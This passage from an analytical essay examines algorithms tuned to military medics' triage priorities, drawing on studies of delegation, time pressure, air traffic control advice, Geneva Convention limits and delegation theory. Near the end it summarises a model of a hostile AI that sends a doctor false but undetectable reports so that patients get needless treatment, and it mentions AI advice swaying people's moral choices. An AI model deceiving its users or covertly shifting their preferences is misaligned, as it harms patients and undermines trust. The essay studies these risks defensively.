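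The learning explanation predicts participants' growing comfort, but there are two other possible reasons for it. Each correction brought the system closer to the user's wishes, and people may get used to new software. A comparison group using a system that did not keep their corrections would have helped to separate these explanations. Participants still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context. Difficult triage decisions are often of this kind, so with more practice medics might delegate the routine choices and keep the difficult ones, which researchers built the tuning to handle.

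Responsibility is the least predictable of the four. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real choice between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, people could choose themselves or delegate, and they delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Those who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities more highly, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as a way to justify passing on responsibility.

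If medics delegate to escape responsibility, adjustable settings could make them less willing to delegate. A medic who has told an algorithm to favour comrades can hardly blame it for doing so. But control would make delegation more acceptable to a hospital commander who is accountable for every decision, since he may refuse to answer for an algorithm he can't influence. Hüholt and Szech's participants had no settings to adjust, so their results support responsibility as a motive but don't show whether control would make people more or less willing to delegate. Researchers could test this by varying both whether people can set the priorities and whether they must later defend the result.

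### Worse decisions and lost time

People often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. In the final round of Dietvorst's two-round experiment, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3. The model alone was off by 18.2, and people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. Participants chose these methods themselves, but the researchers randomly assigned who could choose limited or unlimited adjustment, and the people offered limited adjustment did better overall.

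By a rough calculation, greater use of the model outweighs the harm from bad adjustments if adjustment is limited, but only offsets it if adjustment is unlimited. Given the errors above, the average error is 21.5 percentiles if 47% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on their own forecasts. If 70% use the model, the average falls to 19.9 with limited adjustment but stays at 21.5 with unlimited adjustment.

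Adjustments can also help if the user has information that the algorithm lacks. In Bohlen's experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted bicycle rentals better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. A medic at the scene may notice a wound that is missing from the description the algorithm was given. It would then be better to correct the description than to change the priorities.

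Using an algorithm more helps only if the algorithm is good. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao showed people an algorithm's forecast and then let them submit any forecast they liked. Without a practice stage, people relied on a poor algorithm about as much as on a good one, even though they were free to adjust its forecasts.

A medic can also choose settings that misrepresent his own priorities. If he leaves a patient to search for others and the patient dies, he might then set the algorithm always to stay, although on reflection he would still search in most cases. Researchers could check for this by comparing the algorithm he set with one set from his measured profile, using new probes. If he trusted his own version more but it predicted his answers less well, control would be raising trust while lowering alignment. How far an institution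 should let users change such settings is partly an ethical matter.

Adjustment also takes time. Checking the algorithm's choices for forty casualties, at ten seconds each, would take a medic almost seven minutes. Changing a target once is much quicker, especially with comparative regression, but the medic still has to notice that the setting is wrong and decide what it should be.

The best evidence is for letting people change an algorithm's individual outputs, which is therefore the kind of control a medic has the least time to use in an emergency. Setting priorities in advance avoids the delay, but the evidence that it makes people more willing to delegate is much weaker. Rehearsal might combine some of the advantages of both. Long and colleagues' system can simulate a day of emails in one or two minutes, so users can correct its behaviour many times before it contacts anyone. Medics could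 do the same with simulated casualties, overruling individual choices in training until they were content to lock the settings. But a study of ten people organising seminars can't show whether medics would then accept the algorithm's choices for real patients.

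## What changes when there is no time to deliberate?

A medic who fixes an algorithm's settings during training decides calmly how it should choose in an emergency, but might choose differently under pressure. The experiments on tuned triage algorithms provide little evidence on whether this happens. Medics in McVay's evaluation judged decisions the algorithms had already made, Lee's triage task had no time limit, and neither experiment compared hurried participants with unhurried ones. Better evidence comes from studies of trauma care, logic puzzles and air traffic control in which researchers made people answer under time pressure.

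### How experts decide fast

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and concluded that they rarely compared options. According to Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander instead recognises a situation as a familiar kind, which brings to mind a realistic goal, the cues to watch, what should happen next, and a typical action. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that action, tries to fix any flaws he sees, and turns to the next action that occurs to him if he can't. He takes the first one that is good enough. If events then surprise him, he suspects that he has misread the situation and reassesses it.

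A medic who sees a pale, confused soldier with a thigh wound may recognise severe bleeding and reach for a tourniquet without weighing this patient against the next one. Probes instead require a choice from a list of options. The medic's priorities may still affect what he does in the field, but by influencing which action comes to mind first. Recognition also depends on experience. A medic who has treated hundreds of wounds but never faced forty casualties at once has no familiar pattern for choosing among them.

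Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 trauma clinicians on 12 cases based on real injured children. A recording of about 90 seconds gave the ambulance report, the vital signs and then the examination findings. The clinicians then had 30 more seconds on a countdown clock. They had to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In about half of the decisions, they chose an answer before hearing the examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their answers. This fits Klein's model, although people who may revise an answer have little reason to wait before giving it. Without help from AI, they were right only about 55% of the time, partly because the researchers had picked borderline cases.

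### Hurried and considered choices

People in a hurry use less information. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) cites research in which stress narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory. When a medic leaves out a factor he normally considers, his priorities can appear to change. Suppose he normally gives severity a weight of 0.6 and the chance of survival a weight of 0.4. Patient A scores 0.9 on severity and 0.2 on survival, and patient B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With time to think, he puts B first, by 0.74 to 0.62. If he has time to judge only severity, he puts A first. A researcher who saw only the hurried choice might conclude that he cares little about the chance of survival, when he just had no time to estimate it.

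Time pressure could also make a decision-maker's choices more erratic without changing his aims. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they repeat the probes both with and without time pressure. The table shows two invented medics who each give their usual answer 90% of the time when calm. Under pressure, one gives the same usual answer 70% of the time. The other is still 90% consistent, but his usual answer has reversed on a quarter of the probes.

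| Effect of hurry | Two calm answers agree | Two hurried answers agree | A calm and a hurried answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More erratic choices | 82% | 58% | 66% |
| Different priorities | 82% | 82% | 66% |

For both medics, a calm answer matches a hurried answer 66% of the time. An algorithm set to the erratic medic's calm answers would match his hurried choices as well as any algorithm could. The other medic in effect has two profiles, one calm and one hurried, and which one an algorithm should follow is a moral question.

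The order of the sessions also matters. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people solve puzzles in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Once people had worked with a timer, they stayed fast after it was removed. Researchers who want to profile a medic both with and without time pressure should therefore take the measurements without time pressure first, or leave a long gap between sessions.

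### Reliance on AI under time pressure

In each puzzle, participants prescribed a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. For their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues recruited 316 people and gave only some of them timers. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The table shows the averages without and with timers. A score of 1 means every prescription was the best one, and the last column shows how often people's answers matched the AI's when its recommendation was inferior or wrong.

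| Help from AI | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Agreement with poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown at once | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 36% / 44% |

Under time pressure, showing the advice immediately saved 14 seconds per puzzle and barely reduced accuracy, but people accepted much more poor advice. They did about as well overall because the AI was usually right. With a worse AI, the same habit would have lowered their scores. The earlier experiment had found only a small, non-significant rise in reliance on poor advice, from 51% to 56%, perhaps because the same people worked both with and without timers.

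The effect is smaller in medical image analysis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). If the AI's estimate was 20 points from their own, participants would move an average of 10.8 points towards it under time pressure, instead of 9.6.

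Time pressure can make people rely more or less on AI, depending on whether they see its answer before forming their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with apparently opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's, and accepted its advice more often when they had more time. Anchoring explains both results. People start from the first answer, whether the AI's or their own, and stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry.

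The trauma clinicians mostly started from their own answers. In one version of the test, the AI's recommendation appeared when the recording ended, and in 33% of those decisions the clinician had already moved on to the next case. Clinicians who were still on the case rarely changed their minds, correcting 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had chosen before a correct recommendation appeared. Recommendations still seemed to help, since the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. But answers the clinicians had settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% without AI, so the recommendations probably account for only part of the improvement.

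A medic who sees a tuned algorithm's choice before making his own may well accept it even when it doesn't match his priorities. Acceptance in an emergency would then be weak evidence that the tuning had worked, and the tuning would matter more because the medic would catch fewer mismatches. If he decides first, he may never look at the algorithm's choice, in which case the effort of tuning it would be wasted.

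The clinicians' comments also show a need for tuning. Twelve of them ignored the recommendations. One surgeon asked whose recommendations the system was using and pointed out that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data." Tuning the system to that surgeon, or to a colleague the surgeon trusted, would answer the question, but nobody can explain that answer in the 30 seconds before a decision is due.

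### Fitting the form of help to the person

Some people accept poor advice much more readily than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted it, and called the more accepting half "overreliers". Behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which group a person would be in during the next ten, with or without time pressure. Personality questionnaires predicted this only marginally, if at all, so a system would have to infer it from users' behaviour.

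When the study's participants solved hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% if they saw the AI's advice at once and 70% if they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way, but were faster when they saw the advice at once. A system could therefore make overreliers answer hard questions before seeing the advice and give everyone else the advice at once.

This is an exploratory result from a single 20-minute session with members of the public. The groups also may not differ in how much they trust AI. Someone who can't solve a puzzle is more likely to accept a wrong answer to it, so some of the overreliers may just have been worse at the task.

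The idea is harder to apply to difficult decisions because no advice can be counted as wrong. Trainers could instead set a medic's algorithm to the opposite of his profile in occasional exercises and record how often he notices. A medic who rarely notices would need more protection from a badly measured profile than one who usually does.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have to separate aircraft whose paths are about to cross. They can turn either aircraft left or right or change its speed, and several of these solutions are usually safe. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether controllers prefer automation that solves these conflicts the way they do. "Strategic conformance" is his term for how closely the automation's behaviour and apparent reasoning match the human's, a concept close to alignment.

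Westin avoided having to build a tuned algorithm by presenting human solutions as automated advice. Sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland solved a series of conflicts by hand. Each conflict came up four times, but he rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it. About two weeks later, they met the same conflicts again, this time with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's contrasting but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. Afterwards, they said that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

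| | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Heavy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

The effect of a match on acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.005). This is better evidence than most of the triage results that people prefer a personal match to a generally popular choice, because every solution in the experiment was some controller's own, so the same solution could be a match for one person and a mismatch for another. But Westin didn't pair the controllers, so the balance wasn't exact, and an unusual solution could be the mismatch for several people who all disliked it.

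Heavy traffic raised acceptance of the advice by almost as much as matching it to the controller's own solution did. Westin suggests that busy controllers didn't fully evaluate the advice. In support of this, controllers' agreement ratings differed between their own solutions and their colleagues' by about half as much in heavy traffic as in light traffic, although this change could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Acceptance rates showed a slight change in the opposite direction. Heavy and light traffic also involved different conflicts, two of each, so the advice in heavy traffic may have been easier to accept.

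The most surprising result is that controllers rejected a quarter (64 of 256) of the suggestions that replayed their own earlier solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a smaller study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered whether controllers distrust automation, whether the display hid the reasoning behind the advice, and whether controllers are inconsistent.

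Tests with controllers and trainees did not settle whether they distrust automated advice. Five experienced controllers received some advice labelled as a colleague's and some labelled as automated, and accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions. Some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. Among nine trainees, changing the display made no difference to acceptance. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't, but the sample was too small for that difference to be meaningful.

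When the same conflict came up four times, only three of the 14 controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. But seven consistently steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four consistently steered it in front. All five experienced controllers were consistent in choosing behind or in front, although they disagreed about which was better. A controller can thus follow a steady rule and still dislike a replay of one particular turn. If medics are similar, an algorithm that follows a medic's general priorities could satisfy him more often than one that copies what he did in the most similar past case.

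### A personal model built from six examples

The MAHALO project tried the same idea with computed advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared advice based on the individual controller's habits, advice from a model trained on the whole group, and advice from a program that optimised flight paths regardless of anyone's habits. They tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32.

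| Test | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Advice that they agreed with less |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | Optimised |

The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but only the Swedish results support this. In the first Italian test, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the advice meant to imitate them. The imitation was probably poor, because each controller had solved each conflict only six times, and most had varied in which aircraft they moved and in which direction. Six solutions were too few to train a personal model, so the team analysed them to work out each controller's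 pattern.

Controllers' preferred distance between aircraft explains part of the confusion. The optimised advice had a target distance of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers whose usual distance was closer to the program's target generally responded better to its advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set this distance while the program optimises everything else. One well-chosen setting might be more reliable than a complete personal model built from six examples, and the same could be true for medics whose profiles are based on six probes per scenario.

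### Three ways to share a triage task

The Dutch research organisation TNO tested what happens when people hand their values to an algorithm in advance. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, asked 21 people without medical training to play a hospital doctor in a pandemic. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and there were three intensive care beds and six ordinary ones. Participants did one round alone. They then stated whether a patient's age, gender, family status and profession should count, and did three more rounds in random order:

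- An algorithm gave advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant assigned some of the patients to an algorithm that used the participant's stated values.
- An algorithm that used those values decided about all the patients by itself.

Participants felt less moral strain when the algorithm decided alone, but they liked this arrangement least and found it least believable. The decisions also followed the ethical guidelines less often than those in the other two shared rounds, and fewer simulated patients survived. Decisions followed the guidelines most often when participants and the algorithm divided the patients between them.

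The algorithm's crudeness may help explain the result, although Van den Bosch and colleagues lean towards the view that control exercised in advance is inferior. The algorithm gave each patient one to three points for severity and added the average of five numbers between −1 and 1, one for fitness and four for the social factors. A patient needed three points for intensive care and two for an ordinary bed, so a severely ill patient with even a slightly negative average did not qualify for intensive care. The algorithm also couldn't plan ahead, whereas some participants kept a bed free for sicker patients who might arrive later. A better algorithm with the same division of labour might have done much better.

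The experiment also failed to measure how closely decisions followed people's values. The researchers scored each decision from −1 (against the participant's stated values) to +1 (in line with them). The averages were close to zero in every round, and the researchers concluded that their short yes-or-no questions hadn't captured what people cared about. They may be right, but the score was also slightly negative (−0.14) when the algorithm decided alone, although its formula included the stated values. The shortage of beds may have hidden the effect of those values. Either way, the score can't show whether people acted on their values, because it didn't detect the values in an algorithm that used them.

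The experiment also shows little about time pressure, because participants said they hadn't felt too rushed despite the rapid arrivals. It is still a useful warning that people may welcome relief from a hard decision and yet be uncomfortable with the arrangement that provides it.

### What to settle before the emergency

The target has to be ready beforehand, because measuring a person's priorities takes many probes, repeated both calmly and in a hurry. The medic should also review some cases in which the resulting algorithm would overrule his quick reaction, and decide whether he accepts that. If he first discovers such a case while treating a patient, he won't have time to work out whether the algorithm has his priorities wrong or is taking into account something he forgot.

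The medic and his commander also need to agree on which decisions the algorithm may make and what happens if the medic doesn't reply. Westin tested two versions of the advice. In one, it took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds, and in the other, it took effect unless the controller rejected it. He found no difference, but controllers almost always answered in time. A medic with both hands on a wound may not answer, and what happens to the next patient would then depend on the default.

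Another choice for the planning stage is when to display the algorithm's advice. For decisions the medic has agreed to delegate, the algorithm should act or show its choice at once, since late advice is mostly useless. For decisions he wants to keep, it would be safer to let him decide first and then use the algorithm as a check, though this takes more time.

During the emergency, the medic can still correct the algorithm's facts. He can also switch between a few profiles he prepared earlier, for instance if a helicopter fails to arrive and the casualties have to wait for hours. Switching takes one decision, while adjusting four attributes separately would take several. He should also be able to veto individual choices, but he won't have time to review them all. Even the controllers in Westin's study needed about five seconds to accept a suggestion and seven to reject one.

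The software shouldn't treat a few vetoes as proof that the target is wrong. The controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. If medics behaved the same way, four vetoes in ten decisions would only multiply by 1.7 the odds that the algorithm was following somebody else's priorities. It would be better to record the vetoes and go through them with the medic afterwards, when he has time to say which he still agrees with.

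## Should an algorithm copy the person who relies on it?

A medic who reviews his vetoes after an emergency may find that the algorithm copied him faithfully and wish it hadn't, for example because he had favoured a friend or followed a reflex he wouldn't defend. Introducing a 2024 podcast discussion with the programme's researchers and its advisers on ethics and law, DARPA listed as an open question whether it matters that AI systems reflect the morals and preferences of trustworthy people. It wanted AI that people are "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust. The experiments on trust and delegation study whether people are willing to trust an algorithm. Whether they would be foolish to do so depends on which of the medic's tendencies it copies, how good it is at medicine, and who else has a stake in the decision.

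### Treatment by medical need

International law doesn't allow a military medic to act on some of the tendencies in the programme's profiles. The First Geneva Convention protects wounded and sick soldiers, including the enemy's. Article 12, in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention I* (1949), reads: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinions and similar criteria. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise explains that patients can be given priority for medical reasons but not because of their nationality.

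Affiliation focus conflicts with this rule most plainly when a medic treats a comrade before an enemy with worse wounds. It also conflicts when a medic favors a patient from their own unit over another from the same army, because unit membership isn't a medical reason. The rule also excludes merit focus, because blame isn't a medical reason. Nor is the military mission, which Cohn and colleagues scored in their pilot.

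Tuning can therefore make an algorithm's choices worse by this standard. In the thief example from *ALIGN*, it replaced severity with moral merit, and in the probe that Adams and colleagues published, it replaced neutrality with loyalty to a comrade.

Other attributes are easier to defend. Article 12 allows for differences in risk aversion because it doesn't specify how much risk a medic should accept in a patient's treatment. Article 15 obliges the warring parties to search for the wounded at all times, but it doesn't specify when a lone medic should leave one patient to look for another. The lives-saved attribute is harder to judge. A medic who treats three casualties who can survive before one who is close to death is using medical facts, but the dying patient arguably has the most urgent need. An army's lawyers and doctors would have to settle such cases before anyone set a target.

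Medics sometimes favour their comrades in the confusion of battle without any software. An army that issues them a device set to do the same turns an individual lapse into official procedure, although Article 1 binds states to ensure respect for the Convention. Consent from the wounded wouldn't make this lawful, because under Article 7 they can't renounce their protection.

### Limiting what the algorithm copies

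Developers can measure a tendency without making the algorithm copy it. Hu and colleagues chose their attributes for their relevance to trust and decisions, not because medics ought to have them. A commander could use a high affiliation score to plan a medic's training, while developers could leave affiliation out of the algorithm's target.

To make the algorithm indifferent to affiliation, developers would have to give the attribute a weight of 0 in the distance formula. If they set the affiliation target to 0 instead, comparative regression could bias the algorithm against comrades. In Adams's probe, treating the enemy has the lower score for ingroup bias, so an algorithm with a target of 0 would treat the enemy first even if the comrade were bleeding to death, unless the scores changed with the injuries.

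The remaining attributes could still outweigh medical need, so a safer design would work in two steps. The software would first discard every option that puts a much less urgent patient first, and then apply the medic's profile to the options that remain:

$$o^*=\arg\min_{o\,:\;u_{\max}-u(o)\,\le\,\delta} d(o)$$

Here $u(o)$ is the urgency of the patient whom option $o$ puts first, $u_{\max}$ is the highest urgency among the casualties, $d(o)$ is the option's distance from the medic's profile, and $\delta$ is the largest gap in urgency that the rules permit. Suppose three casualties have urgencies of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, and $\delta$ is 0.1. One medic's algorithm might start with the first casualty and another's with the second, but no medic's algorithm could start with the third. Urgency would have to reflect whether treatment can still help, or the rule would make every medic start with casualties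 who are beyond help.

If $\delta$ is 0, all medics get the same algorithm except in an exact tie. If $\delta$ is large, a profile can override medical need. The army's medical and legal authorities should therefore choose $\delta$, and the medic shouldn't be able to change it. The second step shouldn't use affiliation or merit either, since Article 12 makes no exception for near-ties.

Limits of this kind resolve the legal objection, but they leave less to tune. Merit focus and affiliation focus are two of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues tested individually, and their results don't show how many medics would still prefer the aligned algorithm if developers removed both. A medic who strongly favours comrades would find the limited algorithm a poorer match and might trust it less. That drawback is acceptable because the law already forbids such favouritism.

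In a British project, the medic makes the final decision about who comes first, so the drone that assists them doesn't have to match anyone's values. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe a drone that finds injured soldiers with thermal and visual cameras, collects their vital signs and sends an assessment to the medic. Clinical need guides the priorities. This works well when the medic has time to decide, but it helps less when there are forty casualties and no time, which is the situation where DARPA wanted delegation. Lee and colleagues expect later drones to be more autonomous, but they don't address the ethics of fully autonomous ones.

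### When a poorer match is the better delegate

A lawful algorithm can still be bad at medicine, and medics may trust it anyway if its priorities match theirs. Hospitals can reduce this danger by first testing algorithms on medical questions that have right answers, then tuning only those that pass. But the algorithms that pass will still differ in skill, and a medic may have to choose between one that matches more of his priorities and one that assesses injuries better.

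Suppose a medic faces a series of choices between two patients. A decision-maker can go wrong by misreading the injuries or by applying priorities that differ from the medic's. Assume that the two errors are independent and that either one reverses the choice, so that two errors cancel out. If $v$ is the probability of applying the medic's priorities and $a$ the probability of reading the injuries correctly, the probability of choosing as the medic would if he knew all the facts is

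$$P=va+(1-v)(1-a)$$

| Decision-maker | Applies the medic's priorities | Reads the injuries correctly | Makes the choice he would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic, under fire | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Closely matched algorithm | 95% | 70% | 68% |
| Loosely matched algorithm | 80% | 95% | 77% |

In this invented case, the medic does best by delegating to the loosely matched algorithm, second best by deciding for himself, and worst by delegating to the closely matched one. Further tuning can't make the closely matched algorithm worth using, because even if it applied his priorities every time, it would make the right choice only 70% of the time. The loosely matched one is worth using as long as it applies his priorities in at least 78% of cases.

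The result depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the medic considers a wrong priority more than about 1.1 times as bad as a misread injury, he should make the decision himself. If a misread injury is worse, because it more often kills someone, the case for the accurate algorithm is stronger.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a general theory of this trade-off. Besides values and accuracy, the theory covers a delegate's "reach", the actions and problems open to it. In one example, Alice can open a box that holds a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it when she decides for herself. Bob can look into another box first, which tells him one amount that isn't in hers. But he values every outcome either 4 points more or 3 points less than she does.

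Across the paper's twelve equally likely cases, Bob's choices are worth an average of 1.92 to Alice. They would be worth 2.33 if he had the same information but shared her values. Alice therefore loses slightly more from his different values than she gains from his information, so she should decide for herself. The paper gives Bob a lower score because it omits some of his gains, but the conclusion is the same.

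Reach can affect results even when values and beliefs are identical. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes and earns 0.67 on average by following the best rule. Bob follows the same rule but can also reach two better boxes, and he averages 1.9. In triage, an algorithm connected to a drone might detect casualties whom the medic can't see. Greater reach can also do harm, for example if the algorithm can redirect a helicopter that the medic would have left alone.

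The theory sets an exact condition for delegating every kind of problem. If the two parties share the same values, a person should be willing to delegate every problem only if she "totally trusts" the delegate's beliefs. For any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}\bigl[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{delegate}}(X)\ge t\bigr]\ge t$$

If she learns that the delegate expects at least ten survivors from a plan, she must come to expect at least ten herself. The condition is more demanding when their values may differ. The delegate must then prefer one action to another whenever she would strictly prefer it after learning exactly what the delegate believes and values.

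Much less is enough for a single kind of problem. The paper's example is a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain should let this forecaster decide whether she takes a bet on rain, whatever the price of the bet. She never does worse than she would by relying on her own 50% estimate, and sometimes she does better. But she would disagree with some of the forecaster's choices if she knew how underconfident the forecasts were.

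This supports the more modest version of DARPA's plan, in which a medic delegates certain kinds of triage decision to an algorithm that matches him imperfectly. It doesn't support delegating every decision in a field hospital. Matching the medic also matters most in difficult decisions, where greater medical accuracy may not settle which option to take.

The theory is seriously limited as moral guidance because it measures every outcome by the values of the person who delegates. Under the theory, a medic who favours comrades should choose a delegate that also favours them. Limits based on the other patients' rights would have to come from outside the theory.

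Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise the widespread aim of "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. Checking this match requires knowing which of the system's outputs are correct. A hospital can know this for outputs about wounds, but not for outputs about priorities on which experts disagree.

### Withholding information from the algorithm

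A medic may also not know an algorithm's values, for instance if an enemy could have tampered with it. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much a doctor should reveal to an AI that might be perfectly aligned or hostile. The doctor decides whom to treat based on the AI's report. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated.

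Suppose the doctor knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. She gives the AI a test result of unknown meaning that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, which is worth 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI that knew the same fact could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits what she knows and she can't detect the lie. She would treat the whole larger group, where nobody needs it, and lose 0.6 per patient. If she didn't give the AI the test result, she would treat no one and score 0.

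The doctor can limit the damage from a hostile AI by revealing only features that pick out a small group. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only which 1% have some rare feature. At worst, the doctor then treats that 1% needlessly. The AI can't get the other 99% treated, because she treats a group only if at least half of it needs treatment, and she knows that too few patients do. The possible benefit is just as small. This protection fails when about half of all patients need treatment, because a hostile AI could then make a believable case for treating either group.

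Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a doctor who becomes more pessimistic about the AI should withdraw information one group of patients at a time. She should start with the groups in which almost all or almost no patients need treatment, and rely on the AI longest where the need is evenly balanced, because her own knowledge helps her least there.

Their hostile AI has the exact opposite goal to the doctor's, so the worst case is much too pessimistic for an algorithm that is only loosely matched to a medic. But withholding information could also enforce the limits on tuning. An algorithm that has no information about a casualty's side or unit can't easily favour comrades, whatever its target. A uniform in a photograph or the language of a transcript can reveal the same information, so developers would have to remove those clues too, without removing medically relevant facts.

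### Hurried and considered values

Some medics may have different priorities when they hurry, so an algorithm that accurately copies their rushed decisions may not reflect the priorities they hold when they have time to think. Keswani and colleagues argue that many people want AI to reason as they would "given sufficient time and information". In their survey, more than a quarter of participants rated this essential, and another quarter rated it very desirable. On this view, an algorithm should copy the decisions a medic would make when rested and fully informed.

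There is a good argument for having an algorithm follow the priorities a medic holds on reflection rather than his snap decisions. The reason to follow one medic's priorities is that he stands behind them, which isn't true of a reflex he rejects an hour later. An algorithm can also estimate every casualty's chance of survival in seconds, so it doesn't need to copy the shortcuts a medic takes in a hurry.

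But calm judgement isn't always better. Medics answer probes in safety, and those who have never left a bleeding patient may too readily say they would. A hurried choice can also draw on experience that the medic can't put into words. Trainers could work out which choice to trust by showing the medic both afterwards, along with the facts he lacked at the time. If he prefers the calm choice, the algorithm should follow it. If he prefers the hurried one because the probe left out a real consideration, the probe needs changing.

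Benk and Sokol point out that people often form their preferences while they are deciding, and that an AI may change a user's goals and so change the standard for judging it. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* gives some evidence of this. Participants faced morally challenging military scenarios with support from an aggressive or a conservative AI, and the AI's input swayed their decisions. A medic who has worked with a tuned algorithm for a year might therefore endorse its choices partly because it has changed his preferences.

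Researchers could check whether the medic's priorities had changed by repeating the probes without showing him any output from the algorithm, and comparing the result with his original profile. They couldn't tell from the scores alone whether he had learned something or had only got used to the algorithm, so he and his colleagues would have to discuss the changed answers.

### What patients and commanders can ask for

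When a program chooses health insurance for someone, it makes sense to copy that person's tolerance for risk, because the same person lives with the result. In triage, the medic delegates the decision but the patients live with the result. They didn't choose the medic, and they may be unconscious. The medic's right to decide according to his own values is therefore a much weaker reason for the algorithm to copy him.

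Studies of public opinion suggest that patients want qualities in a decision-maker that tuning could take away. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, first asked 50 British residents what makes a good decision-maker in healthcare triage, then surveyed 800 people to find the main qualities behind such answers. People thought human staff were better at thinking flexibly and feeling for patients, but expected computer programs to be less biased and make fewer errors. In three further studies, with 930 participants in total, people's preference for human staff reversed when the programs performed better, especially on bias and error.

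If patients accept a program because they expect it to be impartial, they have a reason to reject one that copies its user's partiality. Rolison and colleagues asked participants about how healthcare services prioritise patients, not about triage under fire or tuned programs. Still, the finding supports strict limits on attributes such as affiliation.

Outcomes also shape patients' views. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) described diagnoses and allocations of scarce resources, such as ventilators, and varied whether a human or an AI decided and whether the patient got a good result. Participants consistently saw humans as appropriate decision-makers and AI as dehumanising. But when they rated how respectfully the patient had been treated, who decided mattered more for diagnoses, and the result mattered more for allocations.

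Some people may care who allocates a ventilator even when the allocation is good. When one patient gets the last ventilator, another goes without, so a hospital can't choose a rule by whether patients are satisfied with the results. Patients are better understood as having a claim to a rule they could accept without knowing which patient they would be. Most people would reject a rule that favoured the medic's friends, but they might accept one that allowed some difference in attitudes to risk.

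Commanders also have reason to object that personal algorithms would make care inconsistent. If every medic has one, two soldiers with the same wounds may get different treatment because different medics saw them. This already happens with human medics, and tuned algorithms might only preserve the variation. But armies tolerate it partly because they can't remove it from people. They could give every program the same priorities, so someone would have to defend leaving them different.

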